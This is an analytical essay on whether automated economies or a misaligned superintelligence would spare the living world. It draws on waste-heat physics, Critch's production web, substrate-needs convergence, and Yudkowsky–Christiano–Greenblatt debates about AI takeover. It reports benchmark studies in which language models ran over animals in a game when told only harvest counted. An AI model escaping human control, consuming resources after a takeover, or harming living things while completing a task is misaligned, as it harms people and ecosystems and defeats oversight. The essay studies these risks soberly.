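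The machines serve their owners at the start of the thought experiment but may not by the end. If a firm earns 10% a year on its capital and pays its owners 4%, it grows by 6%, while a rival that pays out nothing grows by 10%. Pueyo concludes that firms without effective owners would probably displace the others. He finds hope in this prospect because it gives even the richest people a reason to want a different economy.

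In practice, this pressure may be weak. For centuries, companies that pay dividends have survived alongside companies that don't, and an owner who reinvested every dividend would not fall behind. Selection works against any spending that doesn't produce growth, whether it goes to owners or to keeping a river clean.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which companies gradually give up control. New software lets managers automate most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, and robot factories supply almost anything they need. Eventually this "production web" can run without outside help.

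Few people object at first, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the companies' dealings, and low prices make it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. People need farmland, drinking water and oxygen but the machines don't, so these resources gradually run out.

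Critch varies the details to show that they hardly matter. For example, engineers might lose their jobs before managers do. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Similarly, correcting a single company or machine might not change where the economy is heading.

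The real objectives of the companies in the story are opaque, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Machines that simply obeyed their owners could still take many of the same steps. Suppose a board tells its machine to ask before making any deal that might pollute a river. Rival machines close such deals in minutes, so the company loses business until the board tells the machine to stop asking. The machine has obeyed throughout, but every board in the industry may regret the result.

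The end of the story needs more support, because Critch doesn't estimate how much industry it would take to use up the drinking water. Automated companies would have no reason to do this for its own sake, so they would have to take the water for industry or pollute it as a side effect, on an enormous scale.

### Machines that learn human priorities

Even if machines faithfully pursue what people want, other species will be safe only as far as people value or need them. Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, criticise projects such as "human-compatible AI" for defining good AI purely in human terms. They report that only 8 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles addressed nonhumans. Of 82 publications on AI and sustainability, only 10 treated nonhumans as valuable for their own sake. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), Owe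 warns that even the best-designed general AI could be catastrophic for some nonhumans if it served only human interests.

A machine could learn this neglect from its training data, because AI systems tend to reproduce the biases in that data. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, note that human language is often biased in how it treats nature. Learning values from people's behaviour instead would not fix this, because a machine that learns what a farmer wants by watching the farmer may still learn little about what the frogs in the marsh need.

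Baum and Owe wrote that biases of this kind had received no attention, but researchers have since tested for them. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,003 statements that express bias against animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but rated only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often than for meat, which broadly matches Western attitudes.

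*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do rather than what they say. In a simple game, each model drove tractors across a pasture to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually used about 1% of a full tank of fuel.

| Instructions to the six reasoning models | Share of encounters in which they killed the animal |
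|---|---|
| Harvest, teamwork and morality all count | under 6% in five of the six models |
| Only harvest and teamwork count | over 84% in all six |

In the study by Brazilek and colleagues, all nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. The researchers suggest that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than showing compassion. The models almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they were able to steer around obstacles. Sparing animals didn't have to reduce the harvest much, either, since the model with the best harvest killed only three. The moral instruction was also easy to weaken, as adding four lines about how to drive raised one model's kill rate from 4% to 39%.

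The employer's values can make a large difference too. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers. When the models worked for a neutral booking service, none avoided animal exploitation more often than random choice. When they worked for a company whose brand included care for animals, their rates of avoiding it rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the customer's request, so the low scores partly reflect obedience, though the harm to the animals is the same.

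These tests concern individual animals, whose interests can conflict with protecting an ecosystem, as when people kill rats on an island to save its seabirds. They also show that neglect isn't inevitable. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that the guidelines for people who rate models' answers don't cover compassion for animals, but developers could add it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recommends training models on documents that instil such values, although *Helpfulness Hurts* warns that later training can weaken them. Baum and Owe think the neglect in AI ethics is mostly an oversight, and say that others in the field have generally welcomed their work.

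### Substrate-needs convergence

According to one theory, even a machine that valued every species would not keep doing so. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, defines substrate-needs convergence as the theory that evolutionary pressure to expand will gradually change general AI, which will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. A substrate is the material a thing is made of. The theory applies to machines that can mine, manufacture and repair everything they need without people.

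*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, starting with the claim that no machine, however intelligent, can foresee all the effects of its actions. In a machine civilisation with a million factories, for example, one factory might build slightly more copies of itself than planned because of a fault or an oddity in what it has learned. Those copies would do the same, and factories of this type would become more common. According to the theory, preventing this forever would take more control than any system can have. Because machines and living things need different conditions, the spreading factories would eventually change the Earth to suit themselves and destroy life as a side effect.

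Instrumental convergence, by contrast, concerns what an agent plans. An agent that takes a forest because the land would help with its goal might leave it alone if it had a different goal. Under substrate-needs convergence, no agent has to plan the expansion. The parts that happen to spread become more common, so a good final goal offers no lasting protection. Pueyo's firms also change through selection, but they compete in a market, whereas selection among a machine's parts could happen inside a single superintelligence with no rivals.

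Even if machines have this tendency, it doesn't follow that they must destroy life. Supporters of the theory make the stronger claim that a self-sufficient machine compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and leaves the proof of its central step, about control, for elsewhere. In the comments, one reader objects that small errors don't have to build up. Engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and a superintelligence could devote far more effort to backups and checks.

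For example, suppose a machine keeps three copies of its goal and always follows the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. Checks like these leave very little of the variation that selection needs.

Defenders reply that copying protects information that is meant to stay fixed, whereas a learning machine's code and equipment keep changing. They also cite the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight despite the company's safety procedures as evidence that checks miss problems nobody thought to look for. This is a good reason to expect mistakes. But the theory also requires harmful changes to spread faster than the machine can find and remove them, and the post doesn't show that they would. It also doesn't say how long the process would take,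 which matters a great deal if the answer is millions of years.

The claim that machines and living things have incompatible needs is also too strong. Making silicon chips takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but factories can keep both indoors. The more worrying difference is that a self-sufficient machine might not suffer, as people do, from ruining the living world.

### What could check the competition

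Pueyo's argument, the production web and substrate-needs convergence all rest on the assumption that nothing stops whatever grows fastest from spreading. Pueyo states this assumption openly and leaves out political limits to see what competition would do without them. Restoring those limits can change which firms win.

Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. The careful firm spends 2% of its capital a year keeping a river clean, while the careless firm pollutes it. Both reinvest their remaining earnings.

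| Rule | Careful firm grows by | Careless firm grows by | Careful firm's share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 10% | 29% |
| Both firms must keep the river clean | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| Polluters pay 3% of their capital a year | 8% | 7% | 61% |
| The same charge, but inspectors detect only half the pollution | 8% | 8.5% | 44% |

With no rule, competition favours the careless firm, as Pueyo predicts. A law that binds both firms removes its advantage, and a high enough price on damage reverses it. In general, careful firms gain ground when

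charge for the damage × share of damage detected > cost of avoiding it

With a charge of 3% and a cost of 2%, inspectors have to detect more than two thirds of the pollution.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds something similar in a mathematical model of natural selection among AI systems. Alignment becomes more advantageous when people restrict the systems they judge to be pursuing their own ends, but if people lift the restrictions, selection again favours whatever reproduces best. The paper also suggests that the human effort needed to keep AI aligned may not last, because when everyone shares the benefits equally, each person does better by leaving the work to others.

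*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people will have a good deal of influence over this selection, at least initially, because they will decide which AI systems receive computing resources and therefore which kinds multiply.

Pueyo doubts that governments could regulate the machines, and quotes Stuart Russell's remark that nobody knows how to write rules for such a "bewildering variety of software". Environmental law can avoid this difficulty because it doesn't have to describe software. For example, a limit on how much water a company may take from a river applies whether a manager or a machine runs the pumps. Regulating AI itself may also help. According to Brazilek and colleagues' paper on travel agents, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats risks to non-human welfare as systemic.

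Competition between countries is harder to control. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with the problem by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified it. But relatively few companies made the chemicals, and industry found substitutes for most of them. Limits on energy or land would affect nearly every industry, so a country could gain much more by staying out.

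Machines could make laws easier to enforce. Baum and Owe mention AI systems that analyse images to monitor endangered species. In Critch's story, regulators lose track of the companies partly because they rely on financial records. But a satellite can show that a forest has gone, whatever currency the company used. Damage to soil or groundwater is harder to see, and companies could use machines to hide it. The charge on polluters, like the chess robot's penalty, would have to rise if better technology made polluting more profitable.

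A rule for each firm doesn't limit the total land and energy that firms use, either. Growing at 8% a year, both firms in the example would be about 47 times as large after 50 years, so protecting nature would also require a cap on that total.

Pueyo thinks minimum standards are not enough and wants to change what the economy rewards. Under one proposal, firms would publish scores for their social and environmental performance, and customers and governments would favour those with good scores. This could work like a price on damage if enough buyers acted on the scores. In an economy where most buyers are automated firms, they would probably do so only if the law required it.

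Removing competition would not be enough to protect nature. Soviet planners, not competing firms, ordered the irrigation that destroyed the Aral Sea. Any remedy also has to come while people can still enforce it. Pueyo warns that the point of no return could arrive well before superintelligence, as governments hand more decisions to markets and people come to depend on automated firms.

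## How much heat and extraction the biosphere could survive

If Pueyo's automated firms mastered nuclear fusion, they might never run short of energy, but the living world could survive only so much of the heat they produced. Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

### Where used energy goes

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A car engine turns part of the energy in its fuel into motion and loses the rest as heat straight away. The brakes, the tyres and the air then turn the motion into heat too. A lamp warms the walls that absorb its light. A server that draws 1,000 watts releases 1,000 watts of heat into its building, because its calculations store no energy. Small exceptions, such as energy stored in a new material, hardly affect the total.

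*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) points out that all the energy a society uses heats its surroundings, not just the part it wastes. If engineers double the number of calculations a server does per joule but it still draws 1,000 watts, it gives off as much heat as before. Efficiency reduces the heat only when it reduces total energy use.

Waste heat is separate from greenhouse warming. Burning coal causes both, while a fusion plant would emit no carbon dioxide but would still warm the planet.

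### The energy balance

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable while its inhabitants used more and more energy. Their equation sets the heat arriving at the surface equal to the heat leaving it:

S/4 × (1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing it by 4 averages it over the whole globe, including the night side. A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3, so the planet absorbs roughly 238 watts per square metre of sunlight. Q is the heat from energy use, averaged over the Earth's surface. T is the surface temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start from absolute zero. σ is a physical constant, and τ accounts for the heat that the atmosphere sends back down.

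Without waste heat, the surface would be at about 288 K, or 15°C. Rearranging the equation gives the heat needed for any amount of warming:

Q = 238 × [((288 + warming) ÷ 288)⁴ − 1]

For a warming of 4 K, Q is about 13.5 watts per square metre. Energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, so it would have to grow about 340-fold to cause that much warming. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much as waste heat, so waste heat accounts for little of the present warming.

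Waste heat already matters locally. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) reviews a long line of research that treats it as an important part of a city's heat budget. A 100-megawatt data centre on ten hectares gives off 1,000 watts per square metre, several times the average sunlight the site receives.

The table applies the equation to some possible thresholds, starting from today's energy use.

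| Warming | Possible effect | Heat needed (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 K | Severe climate change | 13.5 | 340 | 580 |
| 6 K | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is rapid | 20 | 510 | 620 |
| 12 K | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 42 | 1,100 | 700 |
| 42 K | The planet starts to lose its water | 172 | 4,300 | 840 |
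| 85 K | The surface reaches 100°C | 432 | 10,800 | 930 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grew by 1% a year, a planet like the Earth would stay habitable for less than about 1,000 years. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in about 1,000 years at 1% growth and in 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. The 67-year estimate applies only if all the world's energy use grows as fast as AI's. Data centres use so little of the total that, at 15% growth a year, they would take almost 40 years to match the world's current energy use.

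The equation probably overestimates how long living things could survive, because it keeps the atmosphere fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If this doubled the warming, 6.7 watts per square metre would be enough to raise the temperature by 4 K, and energy use would cause that rise after about 510 years instead of 580.

The assumption of steady growth is also open to doubt. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that statistical evidence rules out the constant 1% rate that Balbi and Lingam use. If so, the dates in the table are wrong, but this doesn't affect the amounts of heat. Mullan and Haqq-Misra, in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), calculate that 12 K of warming corresponds to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, however long a civilisation takes to reach it.

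### Why a tenfold gain in efficiency buys so little time

The time it takes to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of how far away the limit is:

years ≈ (1 ÷ growth rate) × ln(energy use at the limit ÷ energy use now)

Eight doublings multiply energy use by 256 and nine multiply it by 512, so it reaches 340 times its present level between the eighth and ninth doubling. At 1% growth a year, each doubling takes about 70 years, which gives the 580 years in the table.

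If better machines cut the energy needed for everything to a tenth, and energy use then grew at 1% a year as before, it would have to grow 3,400-fold instead of 340-fold to reach the limit. The extra tenfold growth takes only 3.3 doublings, or 230 years, so the limit would arrive after about 810 years instead of 580.

Continual improvements in efficiency could avoid the limit that a single improvement only delays. If efficiency and output both rose by 1% every year, energy use would never grow. Physics probably prevents efficiency from rising forever. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Today's computers use many times that minimum, so they can still improve a lot, but a computer that had reached it would need more energy to erase more bits.

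### Fusion and sunlight

Living things would be dying from waste heat while most of the fuel remained, much as they died in the Aral Sea before the water ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium, a form of hydrogen suitable for fusion, holds more than 20 million times the energy of all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. But if energy use grew by 1% a year and all of it came from fusion, waste heat would warm the Earth by 4 K after people had burned little more than a millionth of the deuterium.

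Sunlight adds less heat because most of it would have warmed the Earth anyway. A solar panel adds only the light that the ground beneath it used to reflect. For the light that panels capture, Balbi and Lingam give

extra heat = (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ) × power captured

where Aₛ is the share of light that the panels reflect. Perfect panels, which reflect nothing and turn all the light into electricity, would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Fusion adds at least one.

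Real panels do worse than this, and how much worse depends largely on the ground they cover. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale desert that reflects 40 and absorbs 60. Dark panels there would reflect 5 and absorb 95, turning 20 of the 95 into electricity. After people use the electricity, all 95 units have become heat, 35 more than the bare desert absorbed. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 50 units to supply the same 20. On dark ground that reflected only 10 units, the panels would add just 5. Zhu and Zhu call solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects existing heat. That is nearly true on dark ground but much less so in a pale desert. Putting panels in deserts harms the fewest living things but adds the most heat.

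Solar power would run out of land before it overheated the planet. Covering the whole Earth with perfect panels would warm it by about 27 K, but would leave no light for plants. Panels that convert a fifth of the light would need about 0.6% of the land to supply all the energy the world uses today, assuming Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for average sunlight. They would need all the land if energy use doubled 7.4 times.

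### Factories that build factories

At 1% growth, these limits are centuries away. But if machines could do all the work of building more machines, industry might grow much faster, in what some researchers call an industrial explosion. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviews the physicist Damon Binder on the subject.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, revised in May 2026, Binder assumes that robots and computers have replaced every worker but that technology is otherwise the same as today's. Growth then depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. For example, a workshop that could copy all its machines in a year would double every year. Binder makes the same kind of calculation for the whole American economy, using government tables of what each of 398 industries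 buys from the others. The calculation also includes how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out.

The economy could double in about a year if the industries reinvested everything they made, or in about two years if people consumed a moderate share. Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly, even if copper mines needed two or three times as much equipment. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

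These are maximum rates rather than forecasts, and reaching them depends on somebody wanting that much industry. One reader of Binder's post asks who would buy a car every other day. Another replies that rival powers in an arms race could use any amount of industry. Binder finds that moving today's economy onto the fastest path would take several years.

The table shows how quickly waste heat could reach the level that causes 4 K of warming, if energy use grew at the same rate as industry and none of the energy came from sunlight.

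| Growth of energy use | Time to reach 13.5 watts per square metre | Delay from a tenfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 580 years | 230 years |
| 1.8% a year, the average from 1971 to 2018 | 320 years | 130 years |
| Doubling every two years | 17 years | 6.6 years |
| Doubling every year | 8.4 years | 3.3 years |

The temperature would lag behind the heat because the sea warms slowly. But with yearly doubling, even heating the entire ocean by 4 K would take only about six more years.

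Other limits would come before the heat limit. The next table is based on present methods and yearly doubling. The oil row is Binder's estimate, and the copper row uses the 5 billion tons that geologists think exist in known and undiscovered deposits.

| Doublings of industry | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Building the new equipment has used up most of the oil |
| 4 | If the energy is solar, panels cover a tenth of the land |
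| 7 | Miners have extracted all 5 billion tons of copper |
| 7.4 | If the energy is solar, panels cover all the land |
| 8.4 | If the energy comes from fusion, its heat is enough for 4 K of warming |

Substitutes would change the rows for oil and copper. Making panels twice as efficient would delay each solar row by one doubling. After seven doublings, mines would dig up more than 100 times as much rock as they do now. Unless they handled their waste far better than the Ok Tedi mine did, they would ruin many rivers before the copper ran out.

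### Machines that feed on living things

Factories take up land that living things need. A more extreme possibility is that machines could use living things as raw material. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines microscopic robots that copy themselves by consuming plants and animals. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. If the robots were made largely of carbon, living things could supply both carbon and energy. Living things contain about a thousand times as much carbon as the same weight of rock. Freitas thinks such robots would be very hard to design and are highly unlikely to appear by accident.

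In theory, a single robot that copied itself every 100 seconds could have enough descendants to consume the biosphere in about two hours, but heat would prevent this. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules. If the robots worked too fast, they would ignite the wood or boil the water in the material they were consuming. To keep the warming to 4°C, their final doubling would have to take about 20 months, and Freitas estimates that all the doublings slowed by heat would together take about twice that long. Robots that multiplied faster would release heat faster, so people would notice them earlier and could stop them.

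In this case greater efficiency increases the danger. The robots can release only so much heat per day, so the less heat they release per kilogram, the more kilograms they can convert. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the lowest figure Freitas considers, they could complete the final doubling in about 14 hours within the same 4°C limit, though nobody knows how to build anything that efficient.

McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, replies that the robots could kill living things long before converting them. They might turn 10% of the plants and animals they reach into new robots and store the other 90% for later. The destruction would then spread about ten times faster, taking two months instead of 20. McCluskey thinks the calculation should start from the least energy needed to disable living things, which could be lower still. For example, a chainsaw can fell a one-tonne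 tree with a cup of petrol, which holds less than a two-thousandth of the energy in the wood.

McCluskey also doubts that early detection would be enough, since people often notice wildfires, epidemics and invasions early and still fail to stop them. The objection about energy is stronger, and it applies to any argument that heat will hold machines back, because destroying an ecosystem may take very little energy even if heat limits how much machines can use.

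Freitas also estimates that the world contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, and that robots would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of it every year to outpace regrowth. The upper figure is roughly everything that plants grow in a year, which would leave nothing for animals to eat, so the real limit must be well below it. Even the lower figure measures only total mass, which might recover while many species died out if machines cut down old forests and fast-growing plantations replaced them.

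### Could machines boil the oceans?

Some writers on AI predict that a superintelligence would overheat the planet without meaning to. *Prediction*, a forum post, argues that an uncontrollable AI would turn the Earth into a giant computer whose heat would make biological life nearly impossible. Others say such a machine might boil the oceans.

The oceans contain about 1.36 × 10²¹ kg of water. Heating it all to 100°C and turning it into steam would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, most of it to vaporise the water. The remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium hold far less energy, and the heat they release directly would warm the sea by only about 0.1 K. Fusing about 0.02% of the ocean's deuterium could supply enough energy to boil the oceans away.

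According to Balbi and Lingam's equation, the Earth's surface would reach 100°C if energy use rose to about 10,800 times today's level, although water vapour would probably lower that figure. Heating the whole ocean to boiling point at that power would take at least 80 years. Boiling the ocean is therefore physically possible for a civilisation with abundant fusion power, but most animals would die long before it happened.

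One reply is that overheating also harms machines. Freitas gives the example of a tiny force sensor whose readings are wrong 0.2% of the time at 300 K, 3% at 500 K and 16% at 1,000 K. The minimum energy for erasing a bit also rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so it is about 30% higher at 100°C than at 15°C. A machine planning to run for a long time would have good reasons to keep its surroundings cool.

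But machines can tolerate much more heat than most animals. Computer chips routinely run at 60°C or more, so cooling them on a planet 12 K warmer would be harder but still possible. Overheating therefore gives a machine little reason to avoid the warming that would cause ecosystems to collapse, although it does give it a reason not to boil the sea.

If many firms run the machines, each firm has less reason to limit the heat it releases, because the Earth's ability to shed heat is a common-pool resource like the fishers' lake.

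Machines could also cool the planet in ways that harm living things. Balbi and Lingam mention shades in space that would block some sunlight. Cancelling 13.5 watts of heat per square metre would require blocking about 6% of sunlight, and cancelling 172 watts would require blocking 72%. The larger cut might suit machines that ran on fusion, but it would leave plants in deep shade.

### Moving industry into space

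Balbi and Lingam see three paths for a species whose energy use keeps growing: it can die out, stop growing, or move into space, where it could generate energy and shed heat over a much larger area. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving AI data centres into space for this reason. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them. Smith works at Blue Origin, another rocket company, and so has a commercial interest in the idea, though this doesn't affect the physics.

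The machines would have to use the energy in space as well as collect it there, because beaming it down to Earth would add heat just as fusion does.

Space is an inconvenient place to cool equipment, even though it is cold. Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is a good insulator, so equipment can lose heat only by radiating it. At 300 K, a perfect radiator sheds about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface. At 373 K it would need less than half as much, because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature.

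Launching equipment also heats the Earth, and Zhu and Zhu note that a data centre has to run long enough in orbit to make up for its own launch. If a rocket burns 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it lifts, and each kilogram of the data centre uses 50 watts, the computers would keep as much heat off the Earth in about four months as their launch released. Making the computers would add more heat and use metal.

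Machines could therefore avoid the heat limit by moving into space, provided they have a reason to go there. At first, this would do less to limit extraction, because the early satellites and radiators would come from mines and factories on Earth. Those mines would keep growing with the fleet until machines could get their metals from the Moon or asteroids.

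## Whether powerful machines would leave the living world alone

Space has more energy, more metal and more room to shed heat than the Earth, so a machine able to work there might leave the forests and oceans alone. If a misaligned superintelligence existed and nobody could stop it from taking whatever it liked, whether it spared the living world would depend on its goals and on how useful living things were to it.

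### A billionaire's $77

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A machine could enclose the Sun in a Dyson shell, a vast layer of solar collectors, and leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight while losing almost none of the energy.

Yudkowsky, in the MIRI essay on sunlight, compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, the same share of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to spend it. Likewise, an agent that doesn't care about the Earth would lose a little by leaving the gap and gain nothing. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could spend $77 on.

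The theorem on indifferent agents follows the same logic, since a machine can take both the Sun's energy and the Earth's. Nate Soares, who co-authored the theorem, adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the machine could destroy the biosphere without touching it, because the Earth would freeze if a complete shell were built around the Sun.

The comparison with Arnault is unfair in one respect. A stranger who asks for $77 is one of billions who might ask, but there is only one Earth, and the machine came from it and learned from text about it. The Earth is therefore more likely than a random cause to matter to the machine. Yudkowsky's main point still holds. The size of the solar system reduces what the machine would give up by sparing the Earth, but that makes a difference only if the machine has some wish to spare it.

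### Nearest things first

Most of the damage could happen long before there was a shell around the Sun in which to leave a gap. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶, so reaching the Sun's output would take about 44 doublings. Within the first nine doublings, industry on the Earth would cover all the land with solar panels or, if it ran on fusion, release enough heat to cause severe climate change. The Earth would then make up nearly all of the machine's resources, rather than a billionth of them.

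Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Soares's post, also thinks that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more plausible threat than a Dyson shell. But he argues that the machine could avoid the damage while giving up little. Keeping the Earth fit for people might delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. A maximiser would lose some resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Christiano guesses that a machine would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people than by sparing them. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth itself, which takes more resources than keeping people alive, would probably require less than a billionth of the machine's resources.

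These estimates assume that the machine is patient and has no rivals. Suppose two machines each double their industry every year, and one pauses for a month to protect the oceans. Its industry is then about 6% smaller than its rival's. If the larger machine wins a war and takes everything, the careful machine could lose its whole future because of that pause, while a machine without rivals would lose almost nothing by pausing. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Forests would be no safer than people in such a war, even if both sides valued them.

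### How much concern would be enough

A lone, patient machine would only need to care very slightly about the Earth to give up a billionth of its resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people readily spend far more on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also expects most minds to have messy preferences, and knows of no example of an intelligent system that would reliably care nothing for the civilisation that made it.

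Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the book's online supplement, predicts that the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI is a machine that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, also in the supplement, the central points in their replies to more hopeful readers are that people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Soares thinks that making a very capable machine care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

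Greenblatt thought it perhaps 85% likely that a machine that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because of its own preferences or trade. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that such machines would care enough, for people's own sake, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on them. Greenblatt says these numbers are informed guesses, and they concern people rather than ecosystems.

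One reader objects that Greenblatt confuses caring slightly about something with devoting a small share of one's resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. If a month's delay means the machine loses a galaxy, it will weigh the living Earth against that galaxy's hundred billion stars.

The disagreement is about what form a machine's concern for the Earth takes. Suppose sparing the Earth always reduces what the machine could achieve by a billionth. One machine values a living Earth at a fixed 5 units, while another sets aside a ten-millionth of whatever it has to protect the Earth.

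| Total value within reach | Cost of sparing the Earth | Machine with a fixed value of 5 | Machine that sets aside a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | spares it | has 100 to spend and spares it |
| 10 billion | 10 | uses it up | has 1,000 to spend and spares it |
| 100 billion | 100 | uses it up | has 10,000 to spend and spares it |

The machine with a fixed value behaves like the chess robot, whose penalty for clearing forest stopped working once the robot improved. Greenblatt accepts that such machines are possible but is referring to the other kind of caring, and argues that people often show it. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The objector agrees that people behave this way but sees little reason to expect it of agents trained by trial and error.

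Existing experiments can't settle whether powerful machines would leave the living world alone. The language models in the tractor game showed some concern for animals, but changing their instructions could suppress it. Nobody has tested whether that concern would persist if the offer were a billion times larger.

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists other critiques of the book, including a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Carlsmith's approach would avoid the problem of the peaches, because a machine that refused outright to destroy ecosystems would not need to weigh the Earth against a galaxy.

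### An inherited wish to conserve

People protect some species that are of no use to them, and a machine trained on human writing might pick up the wish to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that the human wish to conserve is patchy. People campaign for pandas, but few notice when species like the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out. Many people would be glad to eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. If it were easy, many would also want to alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, so that it caused less pain.

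Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine's wish to conserve, if it had one, to be just as mixed up with its other desires. It might keep people but edit out loneliness, or music. Their conclusion is about human happiness, and a machine that conserved only some things would still be much better for wildlife than one that conserved nothing. People who want to keep wild pandas have to protect bamboo forests, which also shelters many species that nobody campaigns for. But a superintelligence that wanted only the pandas might not need the forest. It could house them in a comfortable building and use the land for something else.

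Another objection to Greenblatt is that if small motives are enough to determine what happens to the Earth, a machine could also have the wrong ones. It might act on a small wish to make the planet beautiful or to fill it with intelligent life. Some of these motives would be bad for people but good for nature, such as a wish to save the ecosystem by removing humans, the species that harms it most. Others would harm nature, for example by leading the machine to replace a marsh with something it found prettier.

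### Trade

Some people hope that living things could secure their place by trading with powerful machines. They often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

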